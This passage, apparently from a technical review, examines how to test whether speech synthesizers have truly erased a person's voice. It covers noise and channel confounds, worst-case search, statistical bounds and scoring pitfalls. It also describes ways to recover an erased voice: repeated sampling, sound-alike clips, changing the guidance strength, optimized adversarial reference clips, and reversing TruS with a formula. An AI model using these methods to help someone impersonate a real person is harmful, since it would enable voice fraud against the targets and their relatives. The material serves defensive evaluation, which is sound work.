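An erasure test can use ranks as the comparison with Sky did, but for many outputs. Evaluators would put a recording of the target among recordings of 599 people of the same sex, age group and accent, and rank all 600 by similarity to each output. Before erasure, the target should usually rank first. If the output voice is unrelated to the target, the target should rank in the top 12 for about 2 percent of outputs, or about 10 in 500.

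This assumes that the target's voice is no more typical than the others. Some voices are close to the average and rank high for almost any speaker's speech, so evaluators should also check where the target ranks for speech that the original synthesizer generates without a clip. Like the AUC, ranks do not depend on the range of a verifier's scores, but they do depend on what the verifier measures. If it doesn't measure cadence, the target can rank 300th for an output that a friend would recognize by cadence alone.

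## Ways a score can fall while the voice remains

A similarity score falls when the voice changes, but also when the recording is noisy, the microphone is different or the speaker is frightened. Here, a confound is anything that lowers the score without removing what identifies the speaker. Some confounds come from the erasure itself, which can make the output noisy or distorted. Others are already in the test recordings, so even the unmodified synthesizer gets a low score.

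### Noise and unintelligible speech

In a test of noise removal, Kim and colleagues added noise with ten times the power of the speech to half of each real recording. The similarity score fell from 0.689 to 0.213, and the word error rate rose from 4.3 to 47.9 percent. On the scale where 0 represents a stranger and 1 another genuine recording of the speaker, 0.213 corresponds to only 0.22, although the same person speaks throughout and half of the recording is clean. The voice was also easy to recover, since the score returned to 0.666 and the word error rate fell to 2.4 percent when the original VoiceBox regenerated the noisy half.

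The selective KL divergence baseline had nearly the same figures for its target speakers, with a similarity score of 0.179 and a word error rate of 47.2 percent. Noise like that in the noise-removal test would explain 0.476 of the baseline's 0.529 fall in similarity, or 90 percent. These two averages can't distinguish a voice masked by noise from the absence of a voice. They don't prove that the target's voice was still there under the noise, since two recordings can be equally unintelligible for different reasons.

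The training objective explains why this method produces noise. It minimizes

L = λ·D_R − (1 − λ)·D_T

where D_R and D_T measure how far the outputs for retained and target speakers have moved from the original synthesizer's outputs. With λ = 0.5, L falls whenever D_T grows faster than D_R. Because D_T has no upper limit and nothing in the formula rewards intelligible speech for the target's clips, noise is a good solution. Kim and colleagues tried four learning rates and two values of λ, but the training still failed.

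Reporting the word error rate with every score exposes such failures, but averages can still hide a few good imitations. Suppose a quarter of the outputs are perfect copies with a score of 0.71, and the rest are noise with a score of 0 and a word error rate of 62 percent. The average score is then 0.18 and the average word error rate is 47 percent, the same as in the KL baseline. Evaluators should also report the similarity of the intelligible outputs alone, for example those with a word error rate below 10 percent.

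Evaluators can also test how much of the fall in score comes from noise. They would take the original synthesizer's copies of retained speakers' voices, add noise like that in the outputs produced after erasure, and score the copies again. If these scores fall as far as the target speakers' scores did, the noise is enough to explain the result.

### Damage to every voice

The negative gradient method damaged the output for all speakers, since the network uses the same weights to copy every voice. The word error rate rose from 2.1 to 6.1 percent for retained speakers and from 2.1 to 5.0 percent for target speakers.

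Comparing the falls in similarity shows how much of the change is specific to the targets:

| Method | Fall for targets | Fall for retained speakers | Retained fall as a share of target fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative gradient, VoiceBox | 0.306 | 0.212 | 69% |
| Selective KL divergence, VoiceBox | 0.529 | 0.241 | 46% |
| Sample-guided unlearning, VoiceBox | 0.514 | 0.126 | 25% |
| Teacher-guided unlearning, VoiceBox | 0.539 | 0.018 | 3% |
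| Sample-guided unlearning, rebuilt on F5-TTS | 0.551 | 0.388 | 70% |
| Teacher-guided unlearning, rebuilt on F5-TTS | 0.147 | 0.129 | 88% |
| Teacher-guided poisoning, StyleTTS2, 100 targets | 0.10 | 0.08 | 80% |
| Encoder-guided poisoning with triplet loss, StyleTTS2, 1 target | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0% |

The rebuilt sample-guided method has the lowest target score on F5-TTS, 0.106, but scores for the voices it was supposed to preserve fell 70 percent as much as the target score. With the rebuilt teacher-guided method, they fell almost as much as the target score. These proportions are approximate because the target and retained speakers on VoiceBox and F5-TTS came from different collections of recordings.

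A low share doesn't rule out damage. In the last row, the triplet loss left the retained speakers' similarity unchanged but made the speech for the target's clips noticeably worse.

### Scores below those of strangers

In three of the five experiments that Lertpetchpun and colleagues ran with the triplet loss on StyleTTS2, the score fell below the level that another person's clip would give:

| Targets | Score with another person's clip | Score with triplet loss | Word error rate with triplet loss | Estimated naturalness with triplet loss |
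|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 training speaker | 0.63 | 0.48 | 7.9% | 3.38 |
| 15 training speakers | 0.63 | 0.71 | 3.9% | 4.01 |
| 100 training speakers | 0.64 | 0.72 | 5.3% | 3.74 |
| 1 outside speaker | 0.61 | 0.44 | 9.2% | 2.29 |
| 15 outside speakers | 0.68 | 0.65 | 18.2% | 3.29 |

The unmodified synthesizer had a word error rate of about 2.7 percent for the same targets and an estimated naturalness of about 4.3 out of 5. The three experiments with scores below a stranger's also produced the worst speech by both measures. A score of 0.48 therefore indicates damage, not better erasure than 0.63.

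Damage can lower the score this far without making the voice itself any less like the target's. Suppose that all natural speech shares a common component with squared length c in its embeddings, while the individual components have length 1 and those of unrelated voices are at right angles. If damaged speech keeps only a fraction k of the common component, its score against an unrelated target is

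k·c / √((1 + c)·(1 + k²·c))

With c = 1.5, which roughly reproduces this verifier's high scores, undamaged speech scores 0.60, and speech that keeps 65 percent of the common component scores 0.48.

If the score fell because the speech was damaged, the speech should also score low against everybody else. There is some evidence of this in the experiment with 15 outside speakers, where the average similarity to the other 14 targets was 0.62 with the triplet loss and 0.68 with a substituted clip. But the triplet loss also trains the output away from those other targets. Comparing the output with people who weren't used in training would show whether it had moved away from the targets or from natural speech in general.

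### Recording channel and codec

Milder changes in sound can affect the score without making the words harder to understand. Carbonneau and colleagues measured such effects by dividing each speaker's recordings into two groups, treating one as genuine and the other as synthetic, and calculating how well a verifier could separate them. Because both groups come from the same person, the verifier should perform at chance, which is an equal error rate of 50 percent.

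They then altered one group by adding white noise or applying a filter that changes the balance between low and high frequencies. The emphasis filter replaces each sample xₙ of the sound wave with

yₙ = xₙ − 0.97·xₙ₋₁

At 16,000 samples per second, it lowers a 100 Hz tone by 26 decibels and raises a 4,000 Hz tone by 3. The de-emphasis filter does the reverse. Neither changes who a listener hears, according to Carbonneau and colleagues. The table gives equal error rates for four of their seven verifiers:

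| Comparison | ECAPA-TDNN | WavLM Large with ECAPA-TDNN | WavLM with x-vector | Resemblyzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One speaker against others | 0% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| Same speaker, random halves | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Speech 40 dB above the noise | 47% | 48% | 46% | 42% |
| Speech 20 dB above the noise | 34% | 38% | 36% | 15% |
| Speech and noise equally loud | 5% | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| Emphasis filter | 47% | 43% | 48% | 7% |
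| De-emphasis filter | 38% | 32% | 44% | 1% |
| De-emphasis, then corrected | 50% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The third column is for the same published model that Lertpetchpun and colleagues use. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, an equal error rate of 34 percent means the group averages are 0.8 standard deviations apart, and a rate of 5 percent means they are 3.3 apart. So even the fairly quiet noise at 20 dB shifts the scores considerably.

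Effects of this size matter most for methods that lower the score only partway, such as TruS. Lee and colleagues report no measure of sound quality, so some of the fall they found could come from added noise or a duller sound. This explanation is much less plausible for teacher-guided unlearning on VoiceBox, because the score fell further and listeners also heard a different person.

Codecs, which compress sound for storage or phone calls, can also remove detail that verifiers use. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 speech models on recordings that had passed through various codecs and found an average equal error rate of 25.2 percent. It doesn't give a rate for the same recordings without codecs, so this average doesn't show how much compression contributed. The simplest precaution in an erasure test is to store the clips, outputs and all control recordings in the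 same format.

Carbonneau and colleagues recommend correcting the frequency balance before scoring. Their software measures the average power of the genuine and altered recordings at each frequency, S_genuine(f) and S_altered(f), and applies a filter with the gain

G(f) = √(S_genuine(f) / S_altered(f))

This correction brought most verifiers back to 50 percent. After an erasure, however, it could itself create some resemblance to the target. A person's average frequency balance is partly a feature of the voice, so adjusting an unrelated voice to match the target's balance would make it sound slightly more like the target. Evaluators should therefore apply the same correction to unrelated voices and measure how much their scores rise.

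### Emotion

People change their pitch, loudness and voice quality when they are afraid or angry, and speaker embeddings encode all three to some extent. Kamel and colleagues compared recordings of actors from the RAVDESS collection. The average equal error rate was 8.3 percent when both recordings were neutral, 25.6 percent when one was neutral and the other fearful, and 19.1 percent when both were fearful. Matching the emotion removed only about two fifths of the added error. The averages include five models not trained to recognize speakers, and Kamel and colleagues warn that they have not verified that the trials match across conditions.

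*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a review of how recording conditions affect speaker verification, reports that shouting and whispering also cause large errors. The studies it cites for this used older verifiers, though.

These effects make the test of TruS on emotional speech from CREMA-D hard to interpret, since even the untouched F5-TTS scored only 0.217 there. TruS lowered the score by 0.086 on CREMA-D and by 0.180 on read speech from LibriSpeech. Most of the difference between the final scores, 0.131 and 0.488, therefore existed before erasure.

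The low starting score might mean that F5-TTS copied these actors badly, that the verifier struggled with emotional speech, or both. Scoring pairs of real recordings of the same actor in the same emotion would help separate these explanations. An average of 0.6 would mean that F5-TTS copied the voices badly, while an average of 0.25 would mean that it copied them about as well as this verifier can measure.

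If the average score for different actors is 0.13, TruS reduced the output's resemblance to that of a stranger, but if it is 0.03, about half of the original resemblance remained. Lee and colleagues report neither average and give no word error rate for this test.

### Short recordings, language and accent

A short recording gives a verifier less evidence about a voice. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested 18 public verifiers on more than nine million pairs of recordings. On interviews and other media speech from VoxCeleb, the average equal error rate was 31.2 percent with half a second of speech and 4.7 percent with three seconds. On CN-Celeb, a Chinese collection, the corresponding rates were 36.1 and 15.6 percent.

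An erased synthesizer might stop after a few words or leave long silences, and either would lower its score even if the voice remained. Stopping early raises the word error rate, since missing words count as errors, but long silences may not. Differences in length matter even when no words are missing. When Carbonneau and colleagues separated each person's shorter recordings from the longer ones, the equal error rate was between 30 and 39 percent instead of 50. They recommend that the synthesizer speak the same sentences as the genuine recordings, as Kim and colleagues do. Evaluators should also compare how much speech the outputs contain before and after erasure.

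Accent was among the hardest conditions for the 18 verifiers, with an average equal error rate of 24.8 percent. A synthesizer could therefore get a lower score if it gave a Scottish target an American accent but kept the timbre. Changes of language caused fewer errors, with an average rate below 15.5 percent, though Shangguan and colleagues tested them with only one collection.

These rates count both strangers the verifier mistook for the speaker and speakers it failed to recognize. Only the second kind of error makes an erasure look more effective than it is. The collections also differ in several ways, so the rates do not isolate the effect of accent or language.

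The three main erasure studies ran their tests in English, so a change of language could not lower their scores, but this leaves open whether a voice would stay erased in another language. If an evaluator supplies an English clip and asks for speech in Mandarin, the result should be compared with scores from real recordings of bilingual people, one in each language. The average score for two recordings of the same person is what a perfect copy would get, and the average for recordings of two different people in the same two languages is what a stranger would get.

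### Reversible changes

Raising the pitch of a voice by k semitones multiplies its frequencies by 2^(k/12), so a four-semitone shift raises a 120 Hz voice to 151 Hz. Kim and colleagues use pitch as their example of a reversible change, but don't measure how much a shift lowers the score. Carbonneau and colleagues did measure a similar case, the emphasis filter. The filter made Resemblyzer treat one person as two, and correcting for it restored the match completely.

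Evaluators should test for reversible changes by undoing the likely ones and scoring the output again. For pitch, they could try shifts in half-semitone steps from an octave down to an octave up, which gives 49 settings, and keep the highest score. But an unrelated voice with an independent 1 percent chance of passing at each setting would pass at least once 39 percent of the time.

A fairer procedure is to find the best correction on half of a target voice's outputs and apply it unchanged to the other half. If the second half also moves much closer to the target, and unrelated voices do not under the same procedure, the erasure partly disguised the voice instead of removing it.

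Teacher-guided unlearning is unlikely to fail this test because it trains the synthesizer towards a different random voice each time, so no single correction should work. TruS is a more plausible candidate, because it leaves a fifth of the component along the identity direction S, pointing the other way. Someone who knew S could restore the original activations X exactly from the changed ones, X′:

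X = X′ − 6·(X′·S)·S

An attacker with that much access could switch TruS off, so the formula is not itself a threat. But it shows that the step reverses and shrinks the information about the target instead of deleting it. Lee and colleagues did not test whether a listener or a verifier could recover this information from the finished speech.

### Changes that affect only one verifier

After the emphasis filter, Resemblyzer had an equal error rate of 7 percent on recordings of the same person, while the other six verifiers stayed between 43 and 48 percent. A developer who tested only with Resemblyzer could therefore mistake a simple tone control for an erasure method. Resemblyzer's scores also matched listeners' judgments best in Tang and Groh's study of public figures' voices, so a verifier can match listeners well on ordinary recordings and still be affected by changes that people ignore.

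Scoring the final outputs with verifiers not used to develop the method would expose such a change and take little extra work. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025), a study of ordinary voice copying, used several embedding models to compare 21 synthesized sentences per speaker with 15 other real recordings of that speaker.

The additional verifiers should differ in their training data as well as their design. Shangguan and colleagues tested two verifiers with the same design, CAMPPlus, one trained on VoxCeleb and the other on a Chinese collection. On speech with noise and echo, the VoxCeleb verifier had an equal error rate of 6.5 percent and the Chinese one 23.5 percent. On recordings from different channels and devices, the Chinese one did better, with 14.5 percent against 17.9. A WavLM verifier, probably closely related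 to the one in the StyleTTS2 experiments, ranked 17th of the 18 verifiers overall.

If the rescaled score is near 0 on one verifier and 0.6 on another, evaluators should assume that some of the voice remains until a listening test suggests otherwise. Lertpetchpun and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single verifier is a limitation of their work.

### Whether damaged output protects the target

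A defender of the failed methods could reply that noise can't impersonate anyone. A relative who answers the phone and hears a hiss will not believe the target is calling, whatever caused the low score. This is a good reply if the claim is ordinary suppression, which the KL baseline may satisfy even though Kim and colleagues count it as a failure.

Noise in the output can lower a similarity score by making the target's voice hard to hear without removing it. An impersonator can still use such speech by running it through enhancement software, keeping the clearest of many attempts, or playing it over a bad phone line, where some noise is normal. Evaluators should clean up the damaged outputs with enhancement software, then repeat both the similarity scoring and the listening test. If the target's voice reappears, the noise had only hidden it.

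Even if the voice stays absent, damaged output doesn't support any of the other claims. It doesn't show that the data was removed, because a synthesizer can produce noise whether or not its weights still reflect the target's recordings. Showing full suppression would require searching for clips and settings that avoid the damage, and showing durability would require trying to repair the damage.

The damage may also affect people who never asked to have their voices erased. For retained speakers who somewhat resembled a target, the KL baseline halved the similarity score and raised the word error rate from 5.0 to 8.8 percent.

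## Searching for the worst case

An average similarity score describes a typical output, but an impersonator can generate many outputs and use only the best one. If VoiceBox still copied the target voice once in 1,000 attempts after erasure and produced a stranger's voice the rest of the time, the one success would raise the average by only 0.0006. None of the three main erasure studies appears to report the highest score for a single output, although Lertpetchpun and colleagues plot the distributions of their scores.

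Full suppression means that no input makes the synthesizer reproduce the target voice, so no finite test can prove it. Evaluators can report the highest similarity to that voice that they found in a search of stated size, such as 500 clips, 10 texts per clip and 4 guidance strengths (20,000 outputs). They have to report the search size with the score because extending the search can raise the highest score but never lower it.

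### Estimating the maximum

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, define a measure of this kind for language models that are supposed to have forgotten certain facts. It is the expected highest score among k random outputs:

Mₖ = E[max(s₁, s₂, …, sₖ)]

Generating k outputs once and taking the highest score gives a correct estimate on average, but a noisy one. A steadier method is to generate a larger number n and average the maximum over every possible group of k. If s₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th lowest of the n scores, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimate is

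Mₖ ≈ Σ s₍ⱼ₎·C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)

Suppose five outputs score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.60, and the budget is two. Of the ten possible pairs, the higher score is 0.60 in four, 0.20 in three, 0.15 in two and 0.10 in one. The estimate is the average of these higher scores, 0.34, compared with a plain average of 0.22 for the five outputs.

Reisizadeh and colleagues generate 200 outputs per question to estimate results for budgets of up to 128. The highest score has a weight of k/n, where k is the budget and n is the number of outputs, so at a budget of 128 a single output gets 64 percent of the weight. The formula also can't estimate results for budgets larger than n.

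This measure suits a user who keeps trying at random. An attacker who chooses each new input based on earlier results may get closer to the erased voice with the same number of outputs. For a deliberate search, evaluators should report the highest score found, how many outputs they scored, and whether they had access to the model's weights.

### Clips, texts and starting noise

The most obvious inputs to vary are recordings of the target. Kim and colleagues took their test clips from the same audiobook collection as the recordings they used for erasure. A telephone call, an interview or a recording from twenty years earlier might get the synthesizer to reproduce the voice even if an audiobook clip does not. If so, the suppression depends on how the erasure recordings sounded as well as on the voice.

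Evaluators can add noise or music to the target's clips, change the pitch, or combine the target's speech with someone else's to find where the synthesizer stops treating the voice as the target's. These tests matter most for TruS and the filter, which depend on recognizing the speaker. Lee and colleagues don't report how often recognition fails. If it missed 5 percent of a target's clips, someone who tried 20 independent clips would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one past it.

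Sound-alikes offer a way to get the target's voice from the synthesizer without any recording of the target. In research on speaker verification, *Extrapolating false alarm rates in automatic speaker verification* (2020) defines the worst-case impostor as the person in a group who most resembles the target speaker, and notes that an attacker could find this person with a speaker identification system. *Voice Biometrics Security* (2019) estimates that, at one threshold, a verification system would accept the closest of 100,000 impostors for 95 to 98 percent of target speakers. If all comparisons were independent and equally likely to end in a false acceptance, a false acceptance rate of 0.003 percent per impostor would be enough to produce that result.

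Kim and colleagues gave their erased VoiceBox clips of retained speakers whose voices scored above 0.40 for similarity to a target speaker. The outputs scored 0.622 for similarity to those retained speakers, but the researchers did not score them against the target. If the differences between output and clip are unrelated to the target's voice, the expected similarity to the target is at least about 0.40 × 0.622, or 0.25. This is higher than the 0.169 the model's outputs scored when it was given the target's own clips. Researchers could check this estimate by rescoring outputs they already have. The best sound-alike in a large collection would probably score higher.

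The text can matter because it determines which sounds the synthesizer has to produce and for how long. Evaluators should include very short texts, texts in other languages and texts that repeat the words of the clip, since matching words might lead the network to carry over more of the audible speech. They can also repeat the same request with new starting noise to see how much the result depends on chance, which is the easiest search for an ordinary user to carry out.

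Evaluators should not spend most of the budget on repeated outputs from the same clip. Suppose the synthesizer copies the target voice from 2 percent of clips, regardless of the sampling noise, and never from the others. A thousand outputs from one randomly chosen clip would have a 2 percent chance of revealing the problem, while one output from each of 300 randomly chosen clips would have a more than 99 percent chance.

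### Guidance strength on VoiceBox

Only one published experiment seems to have varied a setting of an erased synthesizer systematically. Kim and colleagues ran VoiceBox at four guidance strengths after teacher-guided unlearning:

| Guidance strength α | Similarity, targets | Similarity, retained speakers | Word error rate, targets | Word error rate, retained speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 0.265 | 0.552 | 2.6% | 3.4% |
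| 0.3 | 0.198 | 0.583 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 (default) | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.187 | 0.629 | 2.4% | 2.5% |

Turning guidance off raised the targets' score from 0.169 to 0.265, or from 0.14 to 0.31 on the rescaled measure. The speech remained intelligible, so the user would lose little by choosing this setting.

Kim and colleagues say that the synthesizer relies more on the clip when guidance is off. But greater reliance on the clip should have raised similarity for retained speakers, and it fell. Both results fit a different explanation, that guidance exaggerates whatever effect the clip and text have on the output. The clip moves the output towards the speaker's voice for a retained speaker, while the retrained network has learned to move it towards another voice for a target. Without guidance, both effects are weaker, so similarity falls for retained speakers and rises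 for targets.

These scores are averages, so they don't show how close the best outputs came to the erased voice. The scores of Kim and colleagues' different-speaker pairs have a standard deviation of about 0.11 if they are normally distributed. If the outputs after erasure have the same spread, the chance that one scores above 0.46, the lower limit for genuine pairs, can be roughly estimated. An impersonator would need an average of about 225 attempts to get such an output at the default guidance strength, but only 25 with guidance off. A search among unrelated voices would take about 2,300 attempts.

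The estimates depend heavily on the assumed spread. With a standard deviation of 0.074, which Kim, Kang and colleagues report for one of their targets, the estimates would be about 24,000 attempts at the default and 240 with guidance off. The averages therefore leave the number of attempts uncertain by a factor of a hundred, and determining it requires the scores of the individual outputs.

Kim and colleagues tested only guidance strengths from 0 to 1 and varied no other setting. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that raising a language model's temperature, which makes its choice of words more random, revealed little of the information it was supposed to have forgotten as long as another setting, top-p, restricted the model to its most likely words. When they raised top-p, information leaked even at a low temperature. Because settings can interact in this way, evaluators who vary one and leave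 the rest at their defaults could miss the combination that recovers what was erased.

### Bounding a rare success

The formula for the filter's false alarms, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, also gives an impersonator's chance of at least one hit in k independent attempts, where p is the probability that a single output is a hit. If p is 0.1 percent, a small test would almost certainly miss the failure, but an impersonator who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one hit.

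When a test of n independent outputs finds no hits, the upper limit on p, the probability that an output is a hit, at 95 percent confidence is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or approximately 3/n. For 300 outputs, the limit is about 1 percent. But if p were 1 percent, an impersonator with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. To show that the impersonator's chance of success is at most 5 percent, evaluators would have to lower the limit on p to about 0.005 percent, which requires about 58,000 outputs without a hit.

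*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) extends this limit to tests that find hits. With h hits in n outputs, the 95 percent upper limit is the 95th percentile of the beta distribution with parameters h + 1 and n − h. For 1,024 outputs, the number sampled in the paper for individual questions, the limit is 0.29 percent with no hits, 0.46 percent with one and 1.02 percent with five.

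They also give a limit for graded scores that holds at every threshold x simultaneously:

P(score > x) ≤ (share of the n scores above x) + √(ln(1/a) / (2n))

Here a is the accepted chance of error, such as 0.05. With 1,024 outputs, the term added to cover every threshold is 3.8 percentage points, so even if no output is a hit, the test can't rule out a hit rate of 3 percent. Reducing the term to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million outputs, whereas about 3,000 are enough for a single threshold. Evaluators looking for rare imitations should therefore fix one threshold before the test.

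Scholten and colleagues applied the method to a version of the language model Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. When the model always chose the most likely next word, it seemed to have forgotten the answers to questions about them. When the researchers sampled its answers at random, as most applications do, correct answers reappeared, and for 38 percent of the questions the upper limit on the probability of a leak was above 10 percent. With 28 samples, however, that limit would exceed 10 percent even if none of them leaked, so it is not an estimate of the leak itself.

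Speech synthesizers such as VoiceBox always start from random noise, so the erasure studies have avoided the mistake of testing only the most likely output. However, they summarize the random outputs with an average. Scholten and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantees hold only for the inputs tested. The same limit applies to voices, so a thousand safe outputs from one clip don't guarantee that outputs from another clip will be safe.

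### What chance alone would find

Reisizadeh and colleagues' results show how much a long search can find by chance, because they include a model that had nothing to leak. They asked language models about fictional authors invented for a benchmark called TOFU, and sampled up to 128 answers per question. The scores show how often at least one answer contained the correct information. NPO, BLUR-NPO, LoUK and RULE are unlearning methods, the last of them the researchers' own:

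| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 64 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.844 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the facts | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.565 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.692 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.496 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.480 | 0.602 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.041 |

The retrained model was never trained on the facts, but with 128 guesses it got 62 percent of them right. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make a model forget. That may be true of NPO, which scored well above the retrained model at every budget. But BLUR-NPO and LoUK scored below it, so their correct answers could all be guesses. RULE scored only 0.041, so far below the retrained model that the result suggests RULE actively avoids the correct answers. Similarly, the triplet loss moved StyleTTS2's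 output further from the target voice than a stranger's voice would be.

The ranking of the methods also changes with the number of answers sampled. LoUK revealed less than half as much as BLUR-NPO in a single answer, but more in 128 answers. Similarly, choosing a voice-erasure method by average similarity could favour one that is easier to defeat with repeated attempts.

Evaluators cannot calculate the result of a long search from the average success rate either. If the retrained model had the same 16.9 percent chance on every question, at least one of eight answers would be correct 77 percent of the time. The measured figure is 38 percent, because some questions were easy to guess and others were nearly impossible. Hit rates for voices will also differ between targets and clips, so evaluators should estimate the effect of repeated attempts separately for each target and clip before averaging.

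A retrained model can't serve as the control in voice erasure, but evaluators can use other people as controls instead. When the search uses the target's own clips, evaluators can score the same outputs against the target and 99 other people of the same sex, age group and accent, and record each person's highest score. If the outputs are unrelated to the target, the target should rank among the top five of the 100 people only 5 percent of the time. Everyone's comparison recordings should be similar in number and quality, and the target's should come from different sessions than the clips used in the search, so that a shared room doesn't produce a match.

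This control doesn't work for a search that starts from other people's clips, because the evaluators will have chosen those clips for their resemblance to the target. They should instead repeat the whole search, with the same budget, for someone who was not in the training data and whose voice nobody has asked to erase. They must keep that person's recordings out of the inputs, or the synthesizer will copy them. If the search gets as close to this person's voice as to the target's, the result is evidence only that the synthesizer can produce a wide range of voices.

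### Avg-FSSIM and Max-FSSIM

Lertpetchpun and colleagues propose two measures that they describe as a stricter test of privacy. Both compare an output with the erased speakers other than the one whose clip prompted it. If there are F targets, e(u) is the embedding of output u, and ēⱼ is target j's average embedding, then for a clip from target i

Avg-FSSIM = average over outputs of [ Σ s(e(u), ēⱼ) / (F − 1) ], summing over all j ≠ i

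Max-FSSIM = average over outputs of [ the highest s(e(u), ēⱼ) among all j ≠ i ]

Max-FSSIM (FSSIM stands for "forget set similarity") measures whether erasing several people's voices makes the synthesizer produce one of them when given a clip of another. It doesn't compare the output with the voice the user is trying to imitate. Despite its name, it is an average over outputs, so one perfect imitation among thousands would barely affect it.

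| Method | Avg, 15 training speakers | Max, 15 training speakers | Avg, 100 training speakers | Max, 100 training speakers | Max, 15 outside speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified StyleTTS2 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Filter with perfect recognition | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Teacher-guided poisoning | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Teacher-guided, with triplet loss | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
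| Encoder-guided poisoning | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Encoder-guided, with triplet loss | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Lertpetchpun and colleagues conclude from the high maxima that worst-case leakage remains unsolved. They attribute the leakage to crowding, which they also blame for the lower AUC with 100 targets, and they take the higher maxima with 100 targets as confirmation.

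The filter's results don't support this reading. The filter's output imitates a retained speaker, yet the maximum score is still 0.91 with 15 targets and 0.94 with 100. The procedure keeps drawing replacements until one scores below the filter's threshold of 0.86, but that output can still reach 0.91 because average embeddings give higher scores than single recordings.

Maxima of about this size are expected by chance. If an unrelated voice scores 0.70 against each target on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11, the expected maximum is 0.89 among 14 people and 0.97 among 99. Real scores are probably less spread out near the upper limit of 1, which would explain why the measured increase is smaller. On this verifier, almost anyone may well score close to someone in a group of 100, but that would have been true before the poisoning too. Encoder-guided poisoning with triplet loss, the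 method most likely to push outputs from one target towards another, had the same maximum with 100 targets as with 15.

Differences from the filter's scores are more informative than the scores themselves. With 100 targets, teacher-guided poisoning raised the average from 0.70 to 0.74 and the maximum by only 0.01. With 15 outside speakers, it raised the average from 0.68 to 0.70 but lowered the maximum to 0.88. The outputs could be drifting towards an average voice, which would make them slightly more like everyone but slightly less like their nearest neighbour. The lowest maximum, 0.81, comes from the experiment with a word error rate of 18 percent, so damaged speech probably explains it.

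A better version of Max-FSSIM would compare each output's highest score among the other targets with its highest score among the same number of randomly chosen retained speakers.

### Optimized reference clips

Instead of trying existing recordings, an attacker can have software adjust a clip until the synthesizer treats it as another person's voice. Li, Shi and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses in Speaker Embedding based Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech System*, tested clips of this kind on two synthesizers from which nobody had erased any voices. Both have a separate encoder that converts the clip into a speaker embedding, and the researchers had full access to it. One synthesizer is based on VITS, an established text-to-speech design, and the other on a language model. The table shows the stronger of the two attacks:

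| Synthesizer | Reference clip | Clip's similarity to the target | Output's similarity to the clip's real speaker | Output's similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITS | Ordinary | – | 0.370 | −0.001 |
| VITS | Optimized | 0.959 | 0.023 | 0.311 |
| Language model | Ordinary | – | 0.568 | 0.190 |
| Language model | Optimized | 0.841 | 0.201 | 0.377 |

The optimized clips had a reported success rate of 100 percent against the encoders, but a clip counts as successful if its embedding is closest to the target's, whether or not the resulting speech sounds like the target. The speech scored only 0.311 for similarity to the target on the VITS system and 0.377 on the language-model system. On VITS, however, speech made from an ordinary clip scored only 0.370 against its own speaker. The optimized clips therefore covered 84 percent of the gap between an unrelated voice's score and that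 of the system's usual copy, compared with about half on the language-model system. Li and colleagues report no listening test.

These results don't transfer directly to erased synthesizers. VoiceBox and F5-TTS have no separate speaker encoder to attack, so a search would have to work through the whole generation process. StyleTTS2 represents the voice as a short vector, and the poisoning methods changed only the module that generates that vector. The decoder can presumably still produce the target's voice if given the right vector, so evaluators who have the model's weights should test the decoder separately.

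If an optimized clip produces the target's voice, and the control search fails to reproduce a comparable person's voice, the claim of full suppression is false for anyone with the same access. Ordinary suppression could still hold, because no ordinary user would come across such a clip. A clip that works when someone has the weights may also fail on a commercial service, which may compress or clean uploads. When Li and colleagues cleaned the optimized clips before synthesis, the similarity of the VITS system's output to the target's voice fell from 0.311 to 0.044. Someone running downloaded weights can skip the cleaning and can also try to restore the voice by further training.

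A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, since a better search might have worked. Li and colleagues retrained the VITS system's encoder to resist their weaker attack, whose success rate fell from 99.5 to 9.7 percent. The stronger attack still succeeded 37.9 percent of the time. An evaluator who had only the weaker method would have considered the encoder fairly safe. Reports of a failed search should therefore show that the same method can find a voice known to be available, for example by running it on the synthesizer before erasure.

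### Confirming the closest outputs

A search that keeps the output with the highest score also selects for the verifier's mistakes. The corrected correlation between ECAPA-TDNN's scores and listeners' judgments was 0.40 among Tang and Groh's pairs of different people. If the relation is linear, an output that scores three standard deviations above average would be only 1.2 standard deviations above average in how often listeners hear the target, so many of the apparent hits would sound like somebody else.

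Evaluators should therefore search with one verifier and report the best outputs' scores from a second verifier that was not used to choose them. They should then play these outputs to listeners, mixed with the best outputs from the control search, without revealing which is which. If listeners accept both groups equally often, the search has probably found only chance resemblances and verifier errors.

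Listeners should also hear some outputs with ordinary verifier scores. Those scores have a correlation of only 0.40 with listeners' judgments, so the output that sounds most like the target to people may not rank near the top by verifier score, and a search guided by the verifier alone could miss it.

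## Traces of a speaker's recordings in the model

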